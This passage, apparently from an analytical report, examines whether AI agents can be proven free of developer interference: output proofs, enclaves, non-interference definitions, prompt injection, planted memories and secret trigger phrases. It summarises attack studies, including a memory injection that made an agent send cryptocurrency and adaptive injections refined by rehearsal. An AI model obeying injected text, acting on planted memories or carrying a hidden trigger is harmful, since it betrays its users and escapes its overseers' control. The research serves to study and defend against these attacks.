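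A trade order sent to an exchange therefore counts as an output, just as a post does. A prover produces a proof π for the message, and a verifier accepts or rejects it. The scheme has to meet two conditions:

- **Completeness:** the verifier always accepts an honest proof of an authentic message, so Pr[Verify(m, π) = 1] = 1.
- **Soundness:** an attacker with realistic computing power almost never gets a false message accepted, so Pr[m ∉ L_A and Verify(m, π) = 1] ≤ negl(λ). Here λ is the security parameter, which is roughly the length of the keys, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than 1/λᵏ for every k.

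To check a proof, the verifier has to know which agent should have produced it. The Agent Identity Document lists each of the agent's components, with a description (such as the model's name and web address) and what is needed to check that component's proofs (such as a public key). The document's hash serves as the agent's identity, so a host can't swap the model without changing that identity.

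The sample documents in Grigor and colleagues' paper have no field for the system prompt. One sample does include a hash of the procedure that prepares requests to the model, and a developer could build a fixed prompt into that procedure, but the definition doesn't require this. So two agents with the same components but opposite instructions could share an identity. Proofs may also hide the prompt, because the framework treats a verifier who tries to learn it as a threat to the developer's privacy.

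The definition of L_A also leaves the inputs unspecified. Grigor and colleagues require a trace to come from an actual run, not be made up. But if a host starts a real run by telling the model to repeat a certain sentence, the model's output counts as authentic unless the agent's declared configuration forbids such an input.

### The composition theorem

An agent's components may need different kinds of proof, and each kind resists different attackers. Write Adv_core for the class of attackers that the core's proof system resists, and Adv_1 to Adv_n for the classes that the tools' proof systems resist. The composition theorem states that if each component's proof system is complete and sound against its own class, then the combined scheme is complete and sound against

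Adv_A = Adv_core ∩ Adv_1 ∩ … ∩ Adv_n.

The intersection (∩) includes only attackers that belong to every class, so the whole is secure only against attackers that every component resists. The proof is by contradiction. If the verifier accepts a false message and the transcript is consistent, at least one component's proof must be a forgery. But each forgery has a negligible chance of success, and a trace has a limited number of steps, so the total chance is also negligible.

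Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent, VeriTrade, that illustrates the theorem. Claude Haiku 4.5 makes the trading decisions, and an independent notary helps to prove what the model's server returned. Market data comes through an enclave that attests to it. An attacker who can steal the enclave's keys but has no hold over the notary can't forge the model's answer, but can invent a price and get a genuine trade order based on it. This attacker is outside Adv_A, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Adding another tool can shrink the set of attackers the agent resists, but can't enlarge it.

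The theorem also assumes that each outside service behaves as specified and doesn't collude with the host. VET could have shown that a piece of text came from OpenRouter's server, but not that OpenRouter had obtained the text from the model it named.

### What the proofs cost

An ordinary encrypted web connection leaves no evidence for third parties, because both ends hold the same keys and either could write a false transcript afterwards. In a web proof, the agent's host and a notary run the connection jointly. Neither can complete it alone, but only the host sees the text. The notary then signs a commitment to the transcript, and the host can later reveal parts of it while hiding others, such as an access key or a prompt. The host and notary can forge a proof if they collude.

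Grigor and colleagues compare this method with the alternatives:

| Proof system | Where it fits | What the verifier must trust | Approximate running time (no proof = 1×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave relaying messages to an outside service | Outside models and tools | Chip maker, enclave, the service | 1× |
| Enclave running the model or tool itself | Local models and tools | Chip maker, enclave | 1–1.3× |
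| Committee repeating the computation | Small programs with repeatable results | An honest majority | One run per member |
| Repeating the computation only after a challenge | Programs with repeatable results | An honest majority and a challenger | 1× at best |
| Cryptographic proof of the computation | Very small models and tools | The cryptography | 100–10,000× |
| Web proof | Outside models and tools | Notary, the service | 2–5× |

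Grigor and colleagues report that web proofs usually take less than three times as long as a direct call. Their measurements support this for short conversations. For the first message, the five models tested took between 1.16 and 1.77 times as long. This ratio grew with later messages because each new request contains the whole conversation so far. By the 32nd message the range was 1.93 to 7.89, and only one model was still under three. A 32-message session with Claude Haiku 4.5 took 136 seconds, about 2.4 times as long as 32 direct calls would take if each were as fast as the first. Shortening old parts of the conversation would limit the slowdown.

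This delay hardly matters for an agent that posts every half hour, since even the 32nd message took only six to nine seconds. Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a notary or a chip maker, but they are far from practical for a large model. Grigor and colleagues cite about 15 seconds per output for a network with 61,000 parameters, while large language models have billions.

The enclave relay is faster than a web proof, but it handles every message in readable form. If its confidentiality fails, whoever runs it can read the prompts and the access key. VeriTrade took 5.8 seconds per decision with web proofs and 4.2 with the relay. Despite the delay, it used web proofs for model calls to keep the prompts and key secret, and it used the relay for prices, which are public.

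### Authentic outputs that somebody selected

A proof that an output is authentic doesn't show what other outputs the host has thrown away. If an agent recommends a certain token in 5% of its runs, a host who runs it 50 times has a

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

chance of getting at least one such recommendation. The host can publish that one with a valid proof and delete the rest. Every word is the agent's, but the host decided what the public would read. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a host can delay an output or present an old one as new, because their proofs contain no evidence of when a run took place. They propose adding trusted timestamps or public random numbers. These would expose an old proof but not a discarded draft. They reserve the term "host-independent autonomy" for a stronger property that VET doesn't yet achieve.

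TEE_HEE's design is better in this respect. If the published code was running, nobody could choose among drafts, because the sealed control loop did the posting. VET ties the text to a named model service, which was a weak point of TEE_HEE. A developer could use both by sealing the control loop in an enclave and attaching a web proof to each model call.

### What makes an agent "trusted"

Bodea and colleagues use the same kind of hardware as TEE_HEE's makers, but their aim is to let companies run agents on a cloud provider's machines without trusting the provider. They set three requirements for a trusted agent. Isolation must protect the whole computation, including the model's work on the graphics processor. Users must be able to verify every component that shapes the agent's behaviour, whoever supplied it. The system must supervise the agent's actions and record who or what was responsible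 for them.

Omega's isolation and verification go further than TEE_HEE's. The model runs in protected hardware, so no service like OpenRouter comes between the model and the agent. The attested identity covers the model, any additional training applied to it, the agent's code and the prompts. But the prototype lacked the hardware barrier meant to separate agents from the software supervising them. Bodea and colleagues only estimated how much that barrier would slow the system, so their tests don't cover the complete design.

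Omega and TEE_HEE differ on whether an agent should be supervised. In Omega, a policy engine outside the agent's reach checks every call to a tool or another agent. One sample policy stops an agent from buying more than one item, and another requires the user's permission before the agent transfers money. Bodea and colleagues think that permission step makes the agent more trustworthy, but it would disqualify the agent by the standard of TEE_HEE's makers, who wanted every part of an agent to be free of human interference.

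## Non-interference after launch

In their article, TEE_HEE's makers at Nous Research named two problems with ordinary agents: "No Proof of Non-Interference" and "No Detection of Tampering". Integrity deals with tampering. To prove non-interference, a developer must first define interference, and computer security has had a definition since 1982.

### The classical definition

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines non-interference for computers shared by people who have different rights to information. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. This holds if, for every possible history of the machine, the second group would see the same outputs if all the first group's commands were deleted and the machine were run again from the start.

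Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, puts this into symbols. Let α be a sequence of actions and a a final action whose result somebody observes. Write dom(a) for the party who performs a, and purge(α, dom(a)) for the sequence α without the actions of anyone who must not interfere with that party. The machine is secure if, for every α and a,

test(α, a) = test(purge(α, dom(a)), a),

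where test gives the observed result. For an agent, let h be a history of everything anyone did to it after launch, D the developer, and h∖D the same history with D's actions deleted. If out(h) is the series of posts that readers see, D does not interfere when

out(h) = out(h∖D) for every h.

Non-interference was originally meant to protect secrecy. If a general's commands make no difference to what a private sees, the private can't learn anything about those commands. An agent's readers worry instead that its posts may depend on what the developer does. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) explains that the same equation covers both concerns. It also proves that interference is the same thing as a causal effect. D interferes exactly when changing D's inputs can change the outputs while everyone else's inputs stay fixed.

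Nobody can check every history one by one. Rushby gives a version of a theorem by Goguen and Meseguer that reduces the job to single steps. Sort the machine's internal states by whether they look alike to a reader. It is then enough to show that:

- look-alike states give the reader the same output;
- the same action, taken in two look-alike states, leads to two look-alike states;
- any action by the developer leads to a state that looks like the one before it.

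An auditor could search an agent's code this way for any developer action that changes something a later post depends on. Changing a single entry in the agent's memory could be enough to fail the last condition.

### Random agents and the tolerance ε

A language model picks its words partly at random, so two runs can differ even if nobody interferes. Purdue University's *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, a set of lecture slides, notes that the 1982 definition mostly concerns deterministic systems and may be too strict. In one example, a user writes a message, a second user supplies a string of random bits, and the machine combines the two and sends the result to a third user. Deleting the message changes the bits that the third user receives, so this is interference under the definition. But if the random bits are fair coin flips, the result is equally random with or without the message,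 and the third user learns nothing about the message.

The remedy is to compare probabilities. Let P_h be the probability distribution of the agent's posts after history h. The probabilistic version in Tschantz and colleagues' paper requires P_h and P_h∖D to be identical. A more forgiving version allows a small difference ε:

|P_h(E) − P_h∖D(E)| ≤ ε for every h and every E,

where E is any kind of post, such as "recommends a certain token".

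Di Pierro, Hankin and Wiklicky argue for a tolerance in *Approximate Non-Interference* because real systems hardly ever achieve the absolute property. Their example is a cash machine that accepts one PIN out of 10,000. Someone who enters a random PIN can distinguish it from a machine with a different PIN only by entering one of the two correct numbers. The machines' behaviour therefore differs by ε = 1/10,000, which a bank can accept.

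Di Pierro and colleagues measure ε by the single result whose probability changes most. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) also uses the worst-case difference in output probabilities. For an agent that writes prose, checking only single outputs is too lenient. Suppose an order switches an agent from a million equally likely posts praising a token to a million equally likely posts attacking it. No single post's probability changes by more than one in a million, even though the agent has reversed its position. E therefore has to cover kinds of post as well as individual posts.

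A small ε per post can also add up. Suppose that each time the agent posts, the developer has a 1% chance of causing a post that would otherwise never appear. An agent that posts every half hour makes 48 posts a day, and the chance that the developer gets at least one of them is

1 − 0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 0.38.

A developer who claims a small ε should therefore say what period it covers.

Readers would also be slow to notice a small ε. In an example by Di Pierro and colleagues, two programs differ by ε = 1/12. An observer who runs one of them nine times can correctly identify which it is about 60% of the time, and 144 runs raise this to about 84%. By the same formula, a reader would need about 27,000 posts to distinguish, with 95% confidence, an agent that mentions a token in 50% of its posts from one that mentions it in 51%. An agent that posts 48 times a day would take more than eighteen months to produce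 that many.

Tschantz and colleagues prove a more general limit. An analysis that relies only on a system's inputs and outputs cannot soundly establish either interference or its absence, even if the analyst sees every input. An agent that has ignored its developer for a year may still obey an order the developer hasn't tried yet, and an agent that posts what its developer told it to post might have been about to do so anyway. Repeated trials with randomly chosen inputs can provide statistical evidence of interference, but they left the detection of non-interference to future work. Support for the claim that the developer makes no difference therefore has to come from examining how the system works internally.

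### An agent that reads a news feed

Consider a simple agent with published code, sealed in an enclave on a machine its developer runs. It posts every 30 minutes. Before each post, it fetches new items from a newspaper's feed over an encrypted connection and adds them to its prompt. It accepts no other input.

At 12:20 the newspaper reports that a cryptocurrency exchange has stopped customers from withdrawing money. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of warning readers about the exchange at 12:30 if it receives this report, and a 5% chance if it doesn't.

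| What the developer does | Chance of a warning at 12:30 | Does this act interfere? | Can an attestation exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | No | There is nothing to exclude |
| Sends a command to praise the exchange | 90% if the code has no way to receive commands, close to 0% if it does | Only if the code can receive it | Yes, together with a reading of the source |
| Holds back the 12:20 item until 12:35 | 5% | Yes | No |
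| Stops the machine at 12:25 | 0%, because there is no post | Yes | No |

The enclave is best suited to the case where the developer sends the agent commands. If the measured code contains no routine for receiving them, they don't change what the agent posts.

The delay is harder to deal with. Encryption prevents the developer from altering the newspaper's item on its way to the enclave, but the data passes through the developer's machine, which can hold it for fifteen minutes. At 12:30 the enclave's integrity is intact and its attestation is still valid, because the program did exactly what it should with the items it had received.

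Better code could limit the damage if the newspaper signed a dated statement every few minutes, even when it had no news. The program could then refuse to post whenever the latest statement was missing. The developer could no longer cause a misleading post by delaying an item, but could still prevent a post by delaying the statement or stopping the machine. A developer who reads the same newspaper can guess which post is coming and stop the machine for only that one.

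Whether a delay counts as interference depends on what the system includes. If the system is only the sealed program, a late item is an item that arrived at 12:35, the developer has given no input, and the program passes. If the system also includes the machine and its network connection, holding back the item is an action by the developer, and removing that action changes the post. Tschantz and colleagues describe the same effect with Google. Google alone may be free of a certain kind of interference while Google together with its advertisers is not, because an advertiser can react to what Google passes on and change the adverts Google shows. The agent's readers care about the posts, so they need the wider boundary, but the attestation describes only the sealed program.

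A history in which the developer does nothing meets the definition automatically, because it contains no developer actions to delete. But the definition covers every possible history, including those in which the developer holds back an item. This agent therefore lacks non-interference even if its developer never intervenes.

### The developer is also a member of the public

Now let the agent read replies to its posts as well. Strict non-interference becomes impossible, even on a perfect machine that somebody else runs.

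If some reply m would change the agent's later posts when sent by a stranger, the developer can send m from a new account. Deleting the developer's actions from that history deletes m and changes the posts, so the developer interferes. This argument applies to every agent except those whose posts no reply could ever change.

Allowing a tolerance ε doesn't help much. The developer can send anything a stranger can, so ε has to be at least as large as the effect of the most influential reply any member of the public could write. Some people write replies specifically to steer an agent.

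The agent that reads only the newspaper has a milder form of the problem. Its developer can send the newspaper a press release, but the editors decide whether to print it. The developer has influence by this route if the editors are treated as part of the system, but not if their decisions are treated as fixed inputs.

*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) relaxes the definition for agents that have to read untrusted documents. The relaxed definition covers only a chosen bad outcome, such as disclosing a secret or taking a forbidden action. Replacing a harmless document with an attacker's may change the probability of that outcome by at most ε, provided that both documents contain the same permitted information. An agent can then summarise a document without following instructions hidden in it.

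Resistance to forbidden actions limits what a message can do, whoever sent it, so it doesn't distinguish the developer's influence from anyone else's. An agent could resist every forbidden action and still choose all its topics from the developer's messages. An agent that any stranger can talk into anything has a serious security problem, but its developer may have no more control over it than the stranger does.

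### No privileged channel

A weaker property than non-interference comes closer to what people mean when they say that a developer has let go of an agent. Take any history and swap the senders of two messages, so that the developer's message comes from a stranger and the stranger's from the developer. Leave the content and timing of both messages unchanged. If σ stands for such a swap, the requirement is that

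P_σ(h) = P_h for every history h and every swap σ,

or that the two differ by no more than ε. The developer may still influence the agent. If the developer writes "please cover the exchange" at 12:10 and the agent does so, the property holds as long as the same words from a stranger at 12:10 would have been just as effective.

A developer can build an agent that passes this test by having the program remove the sender's name and account details from every reply before the model sees it. The model then has no label it could use to favour the developer. An attestation and a reading of the source can together establish that the running code includes this step. But the agent then can't recognise someone it talked to yesterday, or tell the exchange's official account from a prankster's.

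Rushby's work on "channel control" is a precedent for allowing influence only by approved routes. His main example is a device that encrypts messages. Messages enter on one side as plain text and leave on the other. The body of each message has to pass through the encryption unit, while the address travels through a bypass so that the network can read it. The input side affects the output side, so strict non-interference fails, but the designer wants to guarantee that this influence passes only through the encryption unit and the bypass. Similarly, an agent's developer might be allowed to affect the posts only through the public replies.

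Stating this precisely was difficult. Rushby says that Goguen and Meseguer's own 1982 attempt was incorrect and that Haigh and Young later gave the first satisfactory treatment. Deleting all of a party's actions removes too much, because some of their effects may have travelled by an approved route. Whether to delete an action depends on whether an approved component later passed its effect on, so one has to examine everything that happened after it. Rushby adds that specifying what the approved components must do is a separate problem. In the agent's case, the condition "only through public replies" does not specify how much a public reply can achieve.

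The swap test has its own gap, because a message can contain a secret. If a hidden prompt makes the agent obey a phrase that only the developer knows, the agent still passes, because the phrase would work for any sender. Similarly, an order signed with the developer's key works even when a stranger forwards it, though no stranger could have written it. The test must therefore also require that any message that affects what the agent does be one that a member of the public could have written using public information. Publishing the prompt lets readers check it for secret phrases, but doesn't rule out a phrase that the model learned in training.

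The test also covers only messages. A developer who hosts the agent can hold back the newspaper's feed or stop the machine, which a stranger can't do, so the developer has a privileged channel however fairly the program treats replies. Moving the machine to an independent data centre transfers that channel to the data centre, provided that the code has no update path or timed release of credentials that would return control to the developer. The developer could then defend the claim "I have no privileged channel", but the claim that nobody has one would still be false, because the data centre, the model provider and the platform each have their own.

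### "Nobody interfered" and "nobody could have interfered"

If the developer of the news-reading agent leaves it alone for a year, the developer has not interfered but could have.

Political philosophers make a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone. If freedom means non-interference, they have some. Philip Pettit instead defines freedom as non-domination, and by that definition they have none, because their master still has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". Goguen and Meseguer's non-interference covers everything a party could do, so despite its name it is closer to Pettit's non-domination than to what he calls non-interference.

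An attestation is evidence of a technical barrier against interference. It doesn't record what anybody did after launch. If the barrier is complete, nobody interfered. If an auditor finds a way around it, someone could have interfered, and the attestation is no evidence of whether anyone did. To find out, a verifier would need logs that the suspected party could not have edited, or a statement from someone who was watching the machine.

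The difference matters when someone discovers a weakness and the developer responds that nobody used it. That may well be true, but the operator of an ordinary, unsealed agent could have given the same kind of assurance from the start.

### Host-independent autonomy

VET, the framework that attaches proofs to an agent's outputs, also defines a stronger property that its designers eventually want to achieve. Grigor and colleagues observe that companies call an agent autonomous if it can reason and act without direct human oversight and if they assume no outside party significantly influences its decisions. The researchers reviewed seven platforms for "autonomous agents" and found that none offered autonomy that was independent of the host or formally defined.

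The paper defines an agent as having host-independent autonomy if, in every run, a verifier can authenticate all the outputs they see against the agent's identity document, and the host cannot significantly influence the agent's decisions by covert means. The covert means it lists are manipulating timing, suppressing outputs and exploiting side channels, which are unintended signals such as how long a computation takes. The paper calls this goal "aspirational".

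The definition does not quantify "significantly", which could be done with an ε over a stated period. "Covert" appears to leave out influence the host exerts openly, such as by replying to the agent like anyone else, so in this respect the definition is closer to the absence of a privileged channel than to strict non-interference. It also covers only the host, so it would not restrict a developer who runs the agent on someone else's machine and can still send it signed orders.

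VET's assumptions allow the host to withhold outputs and proofs, to read outputs before passing them on, and to delay or reorder them. If the news-reading agent used VET without an enclave, its host could do all of the following without forging a word:

- **Suppression:** the host reads the 12:30 warning about the exchange and never publishes it.
- **Delay:** the host publishes the warning at 15:00, after withdrawing its own money from a second exchange that the post also names.
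- **Reordering:** the agent warns readers at 12:30 and reports at 13:30 that withdrawals have resumed. The host publishes the report first, so that the warning is the last thing readers see.
- **Covert influence:** the host holds back the 12:20 item, so that the agent itself decides not to write a warning.

The first three acts change what readers see after the agent has decided, while the last changes the decision. A proof attached to the 12:30 post would be valid in every case.

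If an enclave also seals the control loop, as in TEE_HEE, the host can't read a post before it is published and has to guess from public news what the agent is about to write. Numbering each post inside its signed text would reveal missing or reordered posts. A fixed schedule also helps, because if an agent posts every half hour, readers can see when it misses a post. But they can't tell whether the host shut it down or the model provider or platform had a fault.

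These measures detect suppression but don't prevent it. Preventing it would require running the agent on many machines that no single party can switch off. Grigor and colleagues see promise in running agents entirely on a blockchain, where a group of computers repeats and verifies every action, but they consider this too expensive for a state-of-the-art language model.

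## Influence through what the agent reads

What an agent posts depends on what it reads, so anyone who can put text in front of it has some influence over it. This is true even if nobody has altered its code, nobody else holds its keys, and it runs on many independent machines so that no single host can delay its news or suppress its posts.

### Instructions and information in one text

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, describe what an agent has to go on at time t as its context,

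c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t),

where p_t is what users ask for, d_t is outside data such as web pages and replies, k is fixed knowledge and h_t is the stored history. A decision function M, which is mainly the language model, turns the context into a probability for each possible action. An attestation can cover the code that assembles the context, and it can cover M if the model runs inside the enclave. It doesn't cover what d_t and h_t contain on a given day, and someone who changes those changes what an unaltered M does.

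Most programs keep commands and data apart. A spreadsheet, for example, doesn't carry out a sentence typed into a cell. A language model instead receives its instructions and its information as one sequence of text. A developer can label a web page as data, but the labels are also text, and training makes the model likely but not certain to treat the page as data.

### Persuasion and prompt injection

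In ordinary persuasion, a message offers a fact or an argument, and the agent acts on it because it fits the other evidence. Recent agents check such claims fairly well. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) compared 27 agents, and in some of its tasks a user claimed that nothing depended on a certain item when a search result showed that one thing did. The agents went ahead in under a third of these runs, compared with about two thirds when the user made no claim. The false claim made them more careful, apparently because it gave them something to check. The newest models never acted on a false claim.

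*AutoPI* (2026) defines indirect prompt injection as an attack in which an outsider places text in the data, the model treats it as an instruction, and the response violates the intent of the system prompt or the user's message. If a user asks for a summary of her email and a message in the inbox makes the agent delete files, the agent has clearly violated her intent. But some agents have no user, and the system prompt may only tell them to post whatever they find interesting. A reply that gets such an agent to praise a crypto token violates nobody's stated intent. Under this definition, less outside influence counts as injection when an agent's instructions are looser.

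*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the figures as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not a real-world rate. Later models have done better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Opus 5 browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios.

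Such scores depend on what the attacker wants. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), attacks with a fixed goal succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.7% of single attempts, while attacks that pushed it towards a wrong result close to its own task succeeded in 3.4%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 0.8% and 13.7%, and the second rose to 32.4% when the attacker had three attempts. Someone who wants to steer an agent that writes posts will usually want a result close to its task, such as a post slightly more favourable to a certain company.

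### Planted memories

A successful injection may affect only one reply, but if the agent stores the text, or a summary of it, the effect can return weeks later. Patlan and colleagues demonstrated this on ElizaOS, a framework for agents that post online and trade cryptocurrency. ElizaOS keeps private keys away from the model, and neither of the researchers' two attacks exposed them. In the first, the researchers got their test agent to send them a small amount of real cryptocurrency by asking for it in a reply on X. Marking replies as untrusted data stopped that attack. In the second, they used a message on Discord, a chat service, to put a false record of an earlier exchange into the agent's memory. When a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent sent the money to the researchers' account, this time on a test network.

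They also built a benchmark of more than 150 cryptocurrency tasks and 500 attack cases, and ran it on four models. On the strongest, plain injection almost never worked, but a planted memory succeeded 55.1% of the time. Instructing the models to be cautious helped much less against planted memories than against injection. Additional training helped far more, cutting the success rate against one smaller model from 85.1% to 1.7% on simple tasks. In these tests the researchers inserted the false memory directly, so the 55.1% doesn't measure how hard it is to plant one. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises other memory attacks for assuming that the attacker already has access to the memory store or the agent.

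Newer studies start from text the agent comes across during its work. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added one hostile passage to the result of one tool call, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. They tested GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems. The attack succeeded in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system, and in 30% to 71% after the researchers tuned the wording to each system. It worked less well when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, affecting at most about 5% of later tasks, and none with one memory system.

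Models also differ in what they will store. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 saved false memories about its user in up to 99.8% of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 15 of the 200 tests meant to influence an agent's later actions. Companies already try this on the public. Microsoft (2026) found "Summarize with AI" buttons containing hidden instructions to remember a company as a trusted source, but this finding doesn't show whether the attempts worked.

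Sealing an agent makes a planted memory harder to remove. The owner of an ordinary agent can open its memory file and delete a false entry. If the file is inside an enclave and no human can edit it, the enclave protects the false entry along with the true ones.

### True facts that somebody else selected

An agent can also go wrong without reading a single false statement. Suppose it is judging whether a cryptocurrency exchange is sound, and it starts undecided. There are ten true reports, six reassuring and four worrying. Each reassuring report doubles the odds that the exchange is sound, and each worrying one halves them. An agent that reads all ten reaches odds of

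2⁶ / 2⁴ = 4 to 1,

or 80%. An agent that reads only the six reassuring reports reaches 64 to 1, or 98%. One that reads only the four worrying reports reaches 1 to 16, or 6%. All three reason correctly from what they have read.

*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026) tested something similar with ordinary documents. Changing the mix of documents steered one agent's decisions, but changing only their order did not. Among several open-weight models, the response to five documents predicted the direction and size of the effect of 45 others. Simple warnings that somebody had selected the material did not stop the steering. OpenAI's current Codex agents resisted sustained steering much better, though short tests still detected some sensitivity.

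A host can choose which facts the agent sees by holding back items, and a platform can do the same through its feed. A developer with neither power can still post the reassuring reports many times from many accounts. Signatures on the reports would prove where each came from, but not that the agent had seen a fair sample.

### What agents on Moltbook were exposed to

*When Agents Talk*, by 10a Labs, gives the best available picture of what agents come across on an open platform. It covers 228,684 Moltbook posts from seventeen days. A language model classified 18.28% of them as harmful. Most of these, 12.88% of all posts, fell into a "manipulative" category, which includes fear appeals and love-bombing and which 10a Labs warns may be too broad. Only 1.48% of all posts were classified as malicious, such as scams, attempts to steal credentials, and instructions to run unknown software. A security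 specialist reviewed the malicious posts by hand.

At that rate, an agent that read 50 posts chosen at random would have a

1 − 0.9852⁵⁰ ≈ 0.53

chance of meeting at least one malicious post. The real chance could be higher or lower, because a feed is not a random sample and harmful posts came in bursts. On 31 January, one account published 4,999 posts in a single minute. That account and a second one, probably run by the same person, published 7,179 posts in two campaigns, about 3% of the whole collection. One campaign included text that imitated system instructions and told agents to upvote and follow. This happened before the site introduced its verification puzzle.

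These figures measure exposure. 10a Labs did not investigate whether any agent obeyed, and a post can be malicious without being aimed at agents. For example, one of the largest malicious clusters consisted of predictions that civilisation would collapse. The study does establish that a single person could put thousands of messages in front of other people's agents without access to any of them.

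### What the developer knows and a stranger doesn't

A developer who has given up every key can still write to the agent like anyone else, but with better preparation. Knowing the prompt helps the developer choose messages that fit the agent's character and task. The developer can also test messages on private copies of the agent and post only one that worked. If one message in 50 would work, a stranger without those copies has to make dozens of attempts on the live agent, where readers may notice.

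*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much rehearsal can help an attacker. The researchers tried injections, mostly from live websites, on agents carrying out 1,024 tasks. When an injection failed, AI models used the agent's response to revise the text, for up to 64 attempts. The researchers reset the test environment to the same starting point before each attempt, which a developer can do with a private copy but a stranger can't do with a live agent.

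| Model behind the agent | Success of the original text | Success after revision | Success after revision, where the aim was to change something and not only the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

Stronger models resist longer, but attackers who keep trying still succeed more often. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had sixteen cooperating AI agents search for text that would make a model perform a randomly chosen action unrelated to its task. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, the attack had failed in 87 of 100 scenarios after 150 attempts, and in 66 after the full 320. Against each of three open-weight models, it failed in only one scenario.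 The researchers had switched off Google's protective filters outside the model, so a complete product might resist more attacks. A weaker attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, failed in all 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon when it couldn't see the target's reasoning, but succeeded in 8 when it could. A developer may be able to read that reasoning by running a private copy of the model.

A developer can give up much of this advantage by publishing the prompt, the model's name and the agent's memory, because then anyone can build a copy and rehearse on it. Publication makes influence more equal but doesn't reduce it. If the memory stays sealed, nobody has an exact copy, and the developer's launch-day copy becomes less useful for predicting the live agent as the agent's memory fills up.

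### A phrase that only the developer knows

Publishing the prompt and memory doesn't help if the developer has trained the model to respond to a secret phrase. Months after launch, the developer could open a new account and write an ordinary-looking reply that contains the phrase. The agent would read it along with everyone else's replies and act on it. Swapping the senders would not reveal this channel, just as it would not reveal one that relies on a phrase in a hidden prompt.

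One can measure the developer's advantage instead. For an outcome E, such as a post recommending a certain token, let q_D be the highest probability of E that the developer can bring about by writing to the agent. Let q_S be the highest that a stranger can bring about using only public information. The developer has a privileged channel if

q_D − q_S > 0

by more than a negligible amount. Six words chosen at random from a list of 2,000 make 2,000⁶, or about 6 × 10¹⁹, possible phrases. A million guesses would have roughly a one in 64 trillion chance of finding the right one, so the phrase raises q_D and leaves q_S where it was.

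The closest measurements are of trigger phrases that an attacker planted in an agent's memory rather than in its training. *MemPoison* (2026) reports success rates of up to 95% for these triggers, with the agents otherwise performing normally. *SMSR* (2026) reports a rate of 62.6% for an earlier attack of this type. The developer also isn't the only person who could have a private channel, because a stranger could plant a trigger after launch without the developer's knowledge.

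Using the phrase in public risks exposing it. Anyone who suspects a reply can copy it and see whether it works again, and if it does, q_S rises to equal q_D. But someone has to suspect the reply first, and if the agent reads private messages, the developer could avoid even that risk by sending the phrase privately.

### When influence becomes control

A defender of the agent could reply that responding to the world is part of being autonomous. People change their minds when they read the news, and nobody concludes that the newspaper controls them. An agent that no message could affect would be free from interference but hardly autonomous. This is a good answer to anyone who demands that an agent be free of all influence. But a lock also responds to its key, so not every response is a sign of autonomy.

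Reliability is one way to tell influence from control. Someone who can raise the chance of one post from 5% to 10% has influence, while someone who can get any post they like, whenever they like, has something close to control. Kurakin and colleagues' test is informative because the attacker had to get the agent to take an arbitrary action with almost exactly the right details. But reliability isn't enough by itself to show control, because a true report that an exchange has stopped withdrawals may reliably lead an agent with good judgement to warn its readers.

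Concealment is a warning sign of control. An honest argument usually still persuades when everyone knows who made it and why. But an agent that knew somebody had removed all the worrying reports should give much less weight to the six reassuring ones. Dziemian and colleagues required attacks to leave no trace in the agent's final answer, since a user who noticed could step in. Simple warnings about selected evidence have failed, however, so openness doesn't always restore the agent's judgement, and influence can amount to control even when nobody hides it.

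The most telling test is whether the influence bypasses the agent's reasons. One can check this by rewording a message without changing its meaning, or by changing the facts that would make it true. A good argument survives rewording but loses its force when its premises are false, whereas a secret phrase fails when reworded and works whatever the facts are. Injections often look more like the secret phrase. Chen and colleagues found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page as an attack when asked separately. Some of those flags were probably false alarms, since several models also flagged at least a fifth of harmless pages, but the models often seem able to recognise attacks that they follow.

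By these tests, a developer controls the agent if they have a secret phrase that reliably works on it, but not if they persuade it with a good public argument. It is harder to say whether choosing which true facts the agent reads counts as control, because the agent's reasoning is intact. The answer depends largely on how much of its reading one party supplies. A newspaper editor is one of many sources, but a developer who uses a hundred different names to write most of the replies an agent reads can largely decide what it concludes without giving it an order.

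## Influence through design, prompts and training

A developer who never writes to an agent after launch, under any name, may still have determined most of what it will post. Before launch, someone wrote its code and prompt, chose its model and tools, and decided which copy to start. An enclave doesn't undo this influence. It keeps the agent as it was at launch, so it prevents corrections to a biased instruction as well as tampering with an honest one.

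Verifiers can find prior influence most easily in published code, followed by a published prompt, a secret prompt, and the choice of model and tools. It is hardest to find in the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

### A rule in the published code

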